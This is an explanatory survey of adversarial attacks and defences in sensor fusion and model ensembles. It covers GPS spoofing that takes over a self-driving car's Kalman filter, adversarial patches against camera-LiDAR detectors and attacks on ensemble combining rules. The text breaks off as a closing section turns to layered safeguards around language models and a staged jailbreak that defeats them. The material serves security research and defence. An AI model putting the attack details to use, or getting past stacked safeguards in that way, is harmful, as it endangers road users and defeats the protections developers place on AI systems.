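*P* and *R* are variances, the squares of standard deviations. Suppose *R* is 0.04 square metres, for a standard deviation of 20 cm. If *P* is 0.01 (10 cm), the gain is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and a reading that is 1 m off moves the estimate by 20 cm. If *P* is 0.36 (60 cm), the gain is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9, and the same reading moves the estimate by 90 cm.

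This is the right behaviour when errors are accidental, because a filter with a poor estimate should rely more on its measurements. But the formula gives a false reading the same weight as a true one and doesn't count how many sensors agree.

### How an outlier test can reject the honest sensors

Most designs add a test that discards readings too far from the current estimate. The common choice is the chi-squared test, which calculates

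χ² = (z − Hx)ᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ (z − Hx)

or, for one coordinate, (*z* − *x*)²/(*P* + *R*). The usual threshold is 3.841, which an honest reading exceeds about 5% of the time.

The test also accepts readings farther from the estimate when the estimate is more uncertain. With *P* at 0.01, it accepts readings up to 44 cm away, and a reading at that limit moves the estimate by 9 cm. With *P* at 0.36, the limit is 1.24 m, and a reading there moves the estimate by 1.12 m, almost 13 times as far.

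Suppose a false GPS reading 1.2 m from the true position reaches the filter while its uncertainty is high (*P* = 0.36). The statistic is 1.44/0.40 = 3.6, so the reading passes, and the estimate moves by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 m. The update also lowers *P* to 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, because the filter treats the reading as valid. If a genuine LiDAR reading then arrives from the true position, with the same *R* of 0.04, its statistic is 1.08²/0.076, or about 15.3. The filter discards it as an outlier, but the test still accepts further false readings close to the false estimate.

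With *P* at 0.01, the attack fails. A false reading 43 cm from the estimate passes the test but moves the estimate by only 8.6 cm. Genuine LiDAR readings are still well within the limit, and five of them halve the error.

### The take-over effect

Shen and colleagues looked for this failure in the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system already running taxi services in China. The software combines GPS, an IMU and a LiDAR component that matches laser scans to a stored map, and its designers had reported an average error of 5.4 cm. Shen and colleagues replayed a four-minute recording of a real drive and searched ten-second stretches for the false GPS readings that would do the most damage.

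Fusion usually withstood even these best-case attacks, which moved the estimate by less than 50 cm in 71% of the stretches. On a local road, a car has to be about 90 cm off to leave the road and 2.4 m off to enter the oncoming lane. The outlier test kept the first false reading from moving the estimate by more than about 6 cm, and five LiDAR readings then corrected it before the next GPS reading arrived. On synthetic data without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 7.6 cm.

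In 14% of the stretches, however, the error exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially, much as it did when Shen and colleagues removed LiDAR from the updates. They found from the logs that this happened because the filter had begun to reject LiDAR as an outlier partway through. They call this the take-over effect.

The odds of a take-over were about 21 times higher when the filter's uncertainty was high at the start, and about 12 times higher when the LiDAR component reported high uncertainty. Both kinds of uncertainty come from ordinary sensor noise and from inaccuracies in matching scans to the map, which fusion is supposed to compensate for.

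An attacker outside the car cannot see when the filter's estimate is uncertain. Shen and colleagues therefore designed an opportunistic attack that waits for signs of uncertainty before trying to take over the estimate. They tested it on six recorded drives, allowing it up to two minutes. It pushed the estimate far enough for the car to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts, and far enough for the car to enter the oncoming lane in at least 91.3% (though their breakdown by drive lists 91.1% for one drive). On the one drive where they tried both methods, random false positions succeeded in 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, respectively.

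Those rates are for the settings that worked best on each drive. With settings chosen in advance from other drives, the attack succeeded about 84% and 81% of the time. For five of the six drives, Shen and colleagues had no map for the LiDAR component, so they gave the filter perfect LiDAR positions, which should have made the attack harder. They did not test the attack on real cars, but in a simulator running the complete Apollo system, it made the car hit a barrier or a traffic sign.

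One suggested defence is to compare the position estimate with the lane markings in a camera image. But detecting the attack does not recover the car's true position. A car that discards its position estimate may have to stop in the middle of a motorway, so an attacker who only wants to disable it can still succeed.

*SoK* (2025), a review that traces the effects of sensor attacks on a vehicle's behaviour, also lists attacks on GPS, IMUs, cameras, LiDAR and radar that affect the vehicle only if the attacked sensor dominates the fusion. Outlier tests can also miss small errors that build up. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) notes that traditional methods struggle to detect a false position that drifts gradually, and proposes a detector that keeps updating its measure of normal variation.

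### One input against several in a neural network

Designers usually use a neural network to fuse data from several sensors and detect objects such as cars and pedestrians. Some systems run a separate detector on each sensor's data and merge the results. Most recent models instead merge features, the internal numbers that a network computes from each input, and learn from data how much weight to give each one.

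One simple way to combine sensors is to average the scores from each input. Suppose that a system's camera, LiDAR and microphone favour "truck" over the next-best label by 4, 3 and 5 points, an average of 4. An attacker who lowers the camera's margin to −10 brings the average down to −0.67, and the system gives another label even though the LiDAR and microphone still favour "truck". Averaging fails here because it doesn't limit how far one input can shift the average.

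Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, measured how much damage one input can do. They attacked models with three inputs, changing one of them and leaving the other two clean:

maximise L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *x*ᵢ is the attacked input and *x*₋ᵢ is all the others. One task was recognising actions in kitchen videos from the picture, the motion and the sound. A model that joined the three sets of features identified the verb, such as "cut", in 59% of clips. An attack on any one input reduced this to 0.2% or less. Averaging did hardly any better. On the kitchen videos and on a road-scene task, the fused models were not much more robust than a model with a single input under the same attack.

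Yang and colleagues also computed perturbations on single-input models and transferred them to the fused ones. These attacks worked even though the attacker had no knowledge of the fusion step or the clean inputs.

### Attacking only the camera

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked camera-LiDAR systems through the camera alone, because changing what a camera sees is inexpensive. They used adversarial patches, which are patterned areas that an attacker could print and stick to a surface. The camera looks like the less promising target because LiDAR measures distance directly, and LiDAR-only models detect objects in three dimensions much better than camera-only models.

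They tested six fusion models on recorded street scenes. In one attack, they placed the patch on a target object, such as a car, to lower the model's detection score for it. In the other, they placed the patch on the road or elsewhere in the background to hide nearby objects. The table gives the results of the second attack as mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Model | Target's score, no attack | Target's score, patch on target | Precision, no attack | Precision, patch in background |
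|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

With the patch on the target, the average score across the six fusion models fell by 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156, while detection of other objects hardly changed. The camera-only model's score fell by 90%, so the untouched LiDAR data gave the target little protection. A patch in the background harmed only the two BEVFusion models. Cheng and colleagues had predicted this by mapping which parts of the image most affected each model's output. The sensitive areas covered the whole scene for those two models, but mainly the objects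 for the others.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a fusion model is only as robust as its most vulnerable input, even if that input normally contributes little. If so, an attacker can defeat the whole model through that one input. Their physical-world evidence is more limited. They photographed real pedestrians with and without a patch, inserted the photographs into 30 recorded frames and kept the original LiDAR data. The patch lowered the average detection score from 0.672 to 0.217.

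### False readings that agree with the other sensors

Fusion stops some attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, added false LiDAR points to recorded scenes to make systems detect cars that were not there. When they placed the points without regard to the camera images, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion algorithms they tested. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

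They then made the false points consistent with the camera. A single camera records the direction of an object but not its distance, so a car 20 m away and one 40 m away can occupy the same part of the picture. False points in line with a real car therefore match the camera image, even at the wrong distance. This attack defeated all eight algorithms they tested, five of which used fusion.

In simulations with seven of the algorithms, an attacker could use close to 100% of real cars between 15 and 60 m away in this way. The one exception was an algorithm that resisted the attack better beyond 40 m. An attacker would not always find a version of the attack that works, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to an expected success rate. The attack could also hide the real car, though less reliably.

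Defences designed for LiDAR attacks did not stop the attack, and one of them created a new weakness. CARLO, a filter for detected objects, rejects an object as fake if too many laser points seem to pass through it. Hallyburton and colleagues found that false points could make a real car look fake in this way, so that CARLO removed it from the results. This worked at least 40% of the time for cars 50 m away.

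Fusion also requires readings from the same moment. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DejaVu, an attack that delays some sensor readings without altering them. Delaying LiDAR by a single frame lowered the precision of 3D object detection by 88.5%.

### Training a model to find the odd one out

If a model can tell which input disagrees with the others, it can leave that input out. Yang and colleagues built this into the fusion step. Their defence adds a small network, *o*, that compares the features *z*₁ to *z*ₖ from the *k* inputs and outputs *k* + 1 probabilities: one for each input having been attacked, and one for all of them being clean. It also has *k* + 1 ways of merging the features. The merger *e*ᵢ leaves out input *i*, and the last one uses everything. The final result is a weighted sum:

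z_output = Σᵢ o(z)ᵢ · eᵢ(z), for i from 1 to k + 1

Suppose there are three inputs, and the network gives a probability of 0.90 that the first is false, 0.03 that the second is, 0.02 that the third is, and 0.05 that all are clean. The merger that leaves out the first input then supplies 90% of the result, but the first input can still influence the other 10%.

During training, Yang and colleagues attacked each input in turn with PGD. They trained the odd-one-out network to identify the attacked input, and the fusion step to give the right answer despite the attack. They left the networks that extract features from each input unchanged, so on the road scenes they had to train only about 3% of the model's parameters.

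The attackers in the table had full knowledge of the defence. The figures are percentages and show accuracy for kitchen actions and for the sentiment of film reviews, and average precision for cars. The last column shows results for models trained without the attacked input, which give a rough upper limit for a defence that works by leaving that input out.

| Task and attacked input | Ordinary fusion, no attack | Ordinary fusion, attacked | Odd-one-out, no attack | Odd-one-out, attacked | Trained without that input |
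|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, picture | 30.2 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Cars, camera | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.6 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars, LiDAR | 93.5 | 1.6 | 90.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Film reviews, text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

On the road scenes, the defence also beat the best earlier robust fusion method by 20 to 48 percentage points under attack. It did best there because the three inputs carry much of the same information, and the odd-one-out network identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time. In the kitchen videos, where picture, motion and sound overlap less, the network identified the attacked input 73% to 89% of the time and recognised clean inputs as clean only 67% of the time. Inputs that add different information make a model more useful, but the defence then has less shared information to cross-check.

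The defence needs at least three inputs, because with only two, a disagreement doesn't show which one is false. Yang and colleagues attacked only one input at a time, and only by changing the data after the sensor had recorded it. A physical attack might affect more than one input. On the road scenes, two of the three inputs were a camera picture and a depth map calculated from a pair of cameras, so an object that fools the camera could affect both.

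Their PGD attacks also ran for only ten steps, which was too few to expose the weakness of one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. A longer attack, or one with a loss that targets the odd-one-out network, might lower these figures too.

Li and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which adversarial training against attacks on one input of a fusion model made the model less robust to attacks on another. Its designers proposed training against attacks on all the inputs as a remedy. Li and colleagues also describe MMCert, which they call the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input. MMCert uses randomised smoothing to prove limits on what an attacker can do.

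### Exposing a stealthy attack by moving the vehicle

The defences described so far detect a false reading only if it looks wrong. An attacker who knows the system's equations and alarm threshold can avoid detection by sending readings that fit the vehicle's expected movement. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, propose making the vehicle move in ways the attacker does not expect.

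The method first divides the sensors into secure and suspicious ones. It uses the secure sensors, the known equations of motion and fixed limits on noise to calculate every reading that an uncompromised sensor could give. It also calculates every reading that a stealthy attacker could send. At first these two sets overlap, so a false reading can pass as genuine. The system then adds commands to the vehicle's normal controls. The resulting movement shifts the set of genuine readings, while the attacker's readings still follow the expected path. The system detects the attack once a sensor's reading falls outside the genuine set.

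The sets are zonotopes, many-sided shapes that a computer can add and transform cheaply. In one dimension a zonotope is just an interval. For two intervals with centres *c*₁ and *c*₂ and half-widths *r*₁ and *r*₂, the measure of separation that Tian and colleagues use becomes

δ = |c₁ − c₂| / (r₁ + r₂)

and the intervals are separate when δ is above 1. If honest readings could lie between 9 and 11 m and false ones between 10 and 12 m, δ is 1/2. If the extra commands shift the honest interval to between 6 and 8 m, δ rises to 4/2 = 2. At each step, the system picks the commands that increase the separation most, within a set limit. An honest reading can never fall outside its set as long as the noise stays within the assumed limits, so the method should then raise no false alarms.

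Tian and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with a Kalman filter and a chi-squared detector. False satellite-navigation and LiDAR readings pulled the drone visibly off course without setting off the detector. The method caught the stronger of two satellite-navigation attacks 0.7 seconds after the extra commands began, and the weaker one after 1.7 seconds. For LiDAR, the times were 1.4 and 4.6 seconds. The last of these is close to the test's five-second limit, so a still weaker attack might have gone unnoticed.

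The extra commands could change the drone's acceleration by up to 2 metres per second squared in each direction, about a fifth of gravity, which passengers in a car would feel. The method also needs some sensors that the designer knows are secure, which in the simulation were the IMU and the barometer.

A further assumption is that the attacker does not learn of the extra commands in time to copy their effect. Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, got false GPS values past a detector by using information about the vehicle's actual motion. An attacker with that information might also be able to follow the extra movements.

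### Older results and present systems

The take-over effect follows from the gain and the outlier test, so it can arise in any Kalman filter that uses both in the standard way. Tian and colleagues still used that combination as their standard system in September 2026. The success rates are much less general because they come from one version of Apollo's software, the only production-grade system of its kind that Shen and colleagues could obtain. Shen's team also attacked two filters built for general robotics and succeeded every time, but those filters were so unstable that random false positions pushed the estimate off the road in over 95% of attempts. The team could not say whether cars from companies such as Waymo were vulnerable, because those companies do not publish their localisation software.

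Recent tests of learned fusion support the same conclusion as the older ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, October 2026) covers five algorithms that combine cameras with radar. Moderate camera perturbations were enough to cause severe errors in both object detection and depth estimation. Zhou recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking the sensors against each other. However, an attacker can also target a reliability estimate, as the attacks on uncertainty estimators show.

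Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that recent LiDAR-only models were as vulnerable as their predecessors, so a newer detector's greater accuracy does not by itself make it safer. Attackers may also need less access than Cheng and colleagues assumed. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes adversarial objects designed using only the confidence scores of camera and camera-LiDAR detectors, and these objects also worked against other detection systems.

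Much of this evidence still comes from recordings and simulators. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles. Only a few examined attacks on sensor fusion, although vehicles rely on it for redundancy, and few included much real-world testing. The reviewers found no defences that took account of consistency between sensors. They also demonstrated a coordinated attack on two sensors, but only in simulation.

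## Attacks on the rule that combines several models

Many defences run several models, together called an ensemble, on the same input and combine their answers. A single perturbation can affect every model in an ensemble because they all receive the same altered image, whereas a camera and a LiDAR scanner collect separate data. The combining rule determines how many models the attacker has to fool.

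Spam-filtering researchers studied this question before deep learning became dominant. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) examines why and how several classifiers might be harder to evade than one. It models the contest between filter and spammer mathematically, and tests two common designs on SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, by the same three researchers, makes the decision partly random to hide information from the spammer. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defence to keep fresh randomness secret, but an attacker with access to the models can average over it using expectation over transformation (EOT).

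### Four combining rules

Suppose five models each give every class a score, and all five start out right.

| Rule | How it decides | Models to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Picks the class with the highest average score | 1, if its wrong score is high enough |
| Majority vote | Picks the class that most models choose | 3, all with the same wrong label |
| Maximum disagreement | Rejects the input if any two outputs differ too much | 5, or 1 to get a legitimate input rejected |
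| Median | Picks the class with the highest middle score | 3 |

If the ensemble averages logits, one model can outweigh the rest, because a logit has no upper limit. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) calls this a single point of failure. Averaging probabilities limits each model's influence, since no probability can exceed 1, but one model can still decide a close case. If two of three models give "truck" 60% and "bus" 40%, and the attacker gets the third to give "bus" 99%, the average for "bus" is about 60%.

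The median is an order statistic, meaning the value at a fixed rank in a sorted list. If a system uses the *k*th-highest of *n* scores for each class, an attacker has to raise *k* scores to make a wrong class's result as high as they like, or lower *n* − *k* + 1 scores to make the right class's result as low as they like. With ten models and *k* = 3, that means raising three scores or lowering eight. An attacker who changes fewer can move the result only within the range of the untouched scores.

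A perturbation that fools one model often fools others, so these counts can overstate the attacker's work.

### Attacking a majority vote

*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compared voting with summing logits, which always picks the same class as averaging them. The ensemble contained three CIFAR-10 networks, adversarially trained with PGD, TRADES and MART respectively. Under attack, the sum was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the MART network alone. On those attacked images, the TRADES and MART networks were still right about two-thirds of the time, but the PGD network was right only 48.8% of the time, and its logits pushed the sum towards the wrong class. Voting with the same networks was about 57% accurate under the strongest attack tried.

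A vote gives an attacker no gradient to follow, because the count changes only when a model changes its label. Attackers usually target the sum or average of the models' outputs instead, hoping to change the vote as well. This was enough for Tramèr's team to reduce one voting defence to 1.5% accuracy. It works less well on adversarially trained models. An attacker can raise the sum by fooling one model very thoroughly, but this changes only that model's vote.

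Devvrit and colleagues therefore attacked one model at a time. Their attack finds the models that still give the right label and takes a small step against the one that gives it the lowest probability. It repeats this until the vote is wrong. If three models give the right label probabilities of 90%, 60% and 70%, the attack starts with the second. Once that model changes its label, the attack moves to the third. If a step against the third makes the second model correct again, the attack can return to the second.

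With a perturbation budget of 0.03, the vote of the PGD, TRADES and MART models had 65.2% accuracy when AutoAttack targeted the sum, and 57.3% when it targeted whichever correct model was least confident at each step. For a vote of three TRADES networks, the figures were 58.9% and 54.9%. Devvrit and colleagues also tried attacking every pair of models, since two wrong votes out of three are enough. This was less effective, and the number of groups to try grows quickly with the number of models. Eleven models have 462 possible groups of six.

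Voting still improved robustness. Devvrit and colleagues tested all 35 groups of three from a pool of seven adversarially trained networks. The best group had a robust accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for its best member. Without that member in the pool, the best group reached 59.2% and the best single network reached 54.9%. These figures may be too high because they are the lowest accuracy under any one attack, not the share of images classified correctly under every attack.

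### Feature squeezing

He and colleagues asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They measured the average ℓ2 distortion needed to defeat each defence and then the combination, using images from a random sample of 100 test images. Pixel values were on a scale from 0 to 1.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on an image and two filtered copies of it, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. The difference between two outputs is the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the threshold was 0.3076. If one version gets 90% "four" and 10% "nine", and another gets 80% and 20%, the difference is 0.2 and the image passes. The filters are meant to complement each other. One reduces the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other is a median filter, which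 removes large changes to a few.

To attack the whole defence, He and colleagues ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and gave their gradients equal weight. They left the colour-reduced version out of the gradient calculation because rounding removes the gradient, but included it when checking whether an image passed. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image.

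| Defence | Distortion, MNIST | Distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both filters with the disagreement rule | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone (4.76 compared with 3.86). Turning two of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white would give a distortion of about 1.4, while 3.86 corresponds to about 15 such pixels and 4.76 to about 23. MNIST also suits the defence unusually well, because its images are already nearly black and white.

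On CIFAR-10, the combined defence appears weaker than colour reduction alone, but the figure of 0.945 for colour reduction must overstate the distortion an attacker needs. An image that passes the disagreement rule with a wrong label nearly always gets the same wrong label after colour reduction, so it defeats that part too. He and colleagues had attacked colour reduction by following the gradient of a classifier without it and checking whether the rounded images got a wrong label, and they note that this isn't guaranteed to succeed. All these distortions are upper bounds on what an attacker needs, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

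### Specialists and detectors

The second defence, specialists+1, uses one general classifier and two specialists per class. For each digit, one specialist covers only the digits that adversarial images of it most often resemble, and the other covers the remaining digits. If the general classifier and every specialist that covers a digit choose that digit, the system outputs it. Otherwise all the networks vote, and the system can reject the image if the winner's share of the votes is low. Its designers expected that no attack would fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once.

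He et al. picked a wrong digit at random and added up the losses of every network that could output it. On every image, they got all those networks to output that digit, so the defence gave it the highest possible confidence. The average distortion was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier. Some of the increase may come from requiring a particular wrong digit, since the attack on the single classifier seems to have accepted any wrong digit. The defence was weaker against the common confusions that its designers had built it around, where the average distortion was 1.86.

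For the third combination, He and colleagues used three CIFAR-10 detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong's detector is a separate classifier trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Metzen's does the same using the main classifier's internal layers. Feinman's checks whether the activity in the last hidden layer is typical of ordinary images. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it, so the system's score was the highest of the three detectors' scores. Carlini and Wagner's extra "adversarial" class worked as before when this score replaced a single detector's. The attack succeeded on the whole system with a distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone.

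### Why transfer weakens a combination

He et al. also built a separate attack against each detector and tested it on the other two detectors. The figures show how often each attack evaded detection.

| Attack built against | Fools Gong | Fools Metzen | Fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

If one change to an image defeats several parts of a defence, the attacker does not need to combine a separate change for each part. An attacker who knows that a defence combines Gong's and Feinman's detectors would target Gong's, because Feinman's would stop only 4% of the attacks built against it. Gong's would stop 79% of the attacks built against Feinman's.

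The problem is probably worse than the table shows, because each attack targeted only one of the three detectors and an adaptive attacker would target all three. But He and colleagues do not report how often attacks that target no detector evade each one, so the 96% may be partly due to a weak detector rather than a flaw it shares with Gong's.

### CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed the CrossMax rule to stop a single overconfident model from deciding the result. They took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a single extravagant bid does not set the price.

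CrossMax starts with a table of logits, with a row for each model and a column for each class. It subtracts the highest value in each row from that row, then the highest value in each column from that column. It then takes the median or the *k*th-highest value of each column and picks the class with the highest result. In this invented example, an attacker has made the third model give "dog" a very high score. Each cell lists the values for cat, dog and truck.

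| Model | Logits | After the row step | After the column step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 14, 0 | −12, 0, −14 | −12, 0, −11 |

The means of the original logits are 3.7 for cat, 6.7 for dog and 0.3 for truck, so averaging gives "dog". The medians in the last column are 0, −1 and −2, so CrossMax gives "cat".

The same example shows why CrossMax is hard to attack with gradients. If the attacker raises the first model's dog score from 3 to 4, cat's lead in that model halves, but the final results are still 0, −1 and −2, so the output does not reflect the attacker's progress. Under a mean, the same change would raise dog's average from 6.7 to 7. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a cat-and-mouse game in which the model that supplies the *k*th-highest score keeps changing as the attacker tries to raise that score.

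Their full defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, uses CrossMax inside a single network. The network receives four noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Small classifiers make predictions from several internal layers, and CrossMax combines these predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that images altered to fool the final layer had little effect on the classifiers at earlier layers. When they attacked individual earlier layers, the damage mostly stayed near the attacked layer. None of these attacks targeted all the layers together, so they provide little evidence about how the defence would perform against an attack that does.

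### The original evidence for CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three of the networks, without adversarial training, and tested the combination using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. With some adversarial training, it rose to 78% and 51%.

They also tested which steps of CrossMax mattered, using ten separate networks and a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 4% with neither subtraction step, 4% with only the row step, and 0% with only the column step. The row step followed by the column step gave 22%, and the reverse order gave 0%.

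In another test, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, they kept both subtractions but took the mean in the final step instead of the second-highest value. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that gradient masking was very unlikely because it would have caused a much larger fall. But masking could also produce a 19-point fall if the simpler rule were easier to attack, so neither test shows whether the original rule is robust or merely hard to attack.

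Fort and Lakshminarayanan were also confident in their defence because, while attacks on ordinary networks look like noise, attacks on theirs changed images in ways a person could understand, such as dividing a pear into two apples. Robust networks often have this property, but ME-Net had it too and proved much less robust than its designers had reported.

### Replacing CrossMax with a mean

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version of their report and show robust accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. From the fourth row onwards, each attack adds something to the one in the row above.

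| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built against a version with a mean, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging and a different loss, among other changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The fourth row is the most informative. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a mean, they could reliably reduce the network's accuracy. CrossMax might have been making the defence robust, or it might only have been hiding the gradient. To find out which, they tested the original defence, with CrossMax, on the images they had built against the version with a mean. If CrossMax had been providing the robustness, the original defence should have resisted these images, but its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 32.6%.

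All the transferred images were within the budget, and they defeated the original defence. The direct attack could have used the same images but failed to find them. At least 21 of the 54 percentage points therefore came from the attack being weak. The replacement does not prove that CrossMax contributes nothing, because CrossMax might still have stopped some images that would have beaten a mean. The replacement also does not explain the later drops, which came from averaging over the defence's random noise and from a stronger search.

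In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Jordan trained ten networks and combined them once with CrossMax and once in the standard way, leaving out the noise and the multiple resolutions to isolate the rule.

| PGD aimed at | CrossMax accuracy | Standard ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CrossMax | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| The standard ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The images built against CrossMax hardly worked even on the standard ensemble, which has almost no robustness, so PGD had failed to find useful perturbations for either. The images built against the standard ensemble defeated both rules almost equally, so CrossMax gave no measurable protection in this test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported about 17% for a similar ensemble, and Jordan suggests that their stronger attack partly overcame the masking.

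Zhang and colleagues tested single networks without adversarial training. They could not test the larger combinations behind the 72% and 78% figures, because the designers had not released them.

### Training models to differ

If attacks transfer because models share weaknesses, designers can try to train models that do not share them. One method, Adaptive Diversity Promoting, rewards models for disagreeing about the less likely classes. Two models might both classify an image as "panda", while one ranks "gibbon" second and the other ranks "sloth" second. Pang and colleagues proposed this defence, and Tramèr's team reduced its accuracy to 0%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) suggests a further check. If training has reduced transfer, adversarial images built on a substitute model should not fool the ensemble.

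Other methods work on the gradients directly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes one that penalises each pair of models for having gradients *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ that point the same way, as measured by

cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists a later method that pushes gradients towards being perpendicular and also makes the models smoother.

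Perpendicular gradients reduce transfer, but they do much less against an attacker who aims at both models. With two pixels, let the gradients be (3, 4) and (4, −3). A small step along the first raises the first model's loss and leaves the second's unchanged. A step along their sum, (7, 1), raises both. For each unit of length, each loss rises by 25/√50, or about 3.5, compared with 5 for a model attacked alone. To do the same damage to both models, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation only about 1.4 times as long. With *n* perpendicular gradients of equal length, the factor is √*n*, so even nine models would only triple it. (This treats each loss as a straight line, which is reasonable only for small changes.)

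Differences between models still help when the models are already robust. In the voting experiments, the average cosine similarity between perturbations was 0.49 for two TRADES networks and 0.20 for a TRADES and a PGD network. Replacing one of three TRADES networks with a PGD network raised the vote's accuracy under the strongest attack from 54.9% to 56.0%, even though the PGD network was less robust than the one it replaced.

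Error-correcting output codes offer another combining rule. Each class has a string of bits, each network predicts one bit, and the system picks the class whose string is closest to the predicted bits. If the string for "cat" is 00000 and the string for "dog" is 11100, the system still classifies a cat correctly when one bit is wrong, but classifies it as a dog when two of the first three are wrong. Verma and Swami's defence, whose accuracy Tramèr's team reduced to below 5%, used such codes. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) later tried them with fully independent networks and found that these resisted white-box adaptive attacks.

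Adding more models is not enough by itself. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) combined up to 72 classifiers, each trained on images transformed in a different way. In a white-box test, the ensemble's error rate was mostly 10% to 20% lower than that of an undefended model, and each attack took about five times as long to compute. But the test used only the fast gradient sign method, a weak, single-step attack.

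The results are similar outside image classification. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam, and found that ordinary ensembles were not reliably more robust than single models against adaptive attackers. Their method, which adversarially trains against several kinds of attack and searches for the best weight to give each, resisted the adaptive attacks they tried. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* describes recent work that also uses adversarial training, for image ensembles. Some methods train against attacks on a variety of public models, and others save time by using faster but weaker attacks.

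An ensemble may protect better against attackers who cannot read its weights. *TransferBench* tested attacks that build an image against several substitute models and transfer it to an unseen target. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, existing methods failed to generalise to the harder cases, and refining the images by querying the target helped little or not at all.

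## Stacked safeguards around a language model

Unlike the models in an ensemble, which all answer the same question, the safeguards around a language model usually do different jobs. Developers combine them hoping that one will stop a harmful request that another misses. The main threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic and OpenAI protected Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with stacks of this kind, and show that an attack designed for the stages of a layered pipeline can defeat it.

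### The parts of a stack

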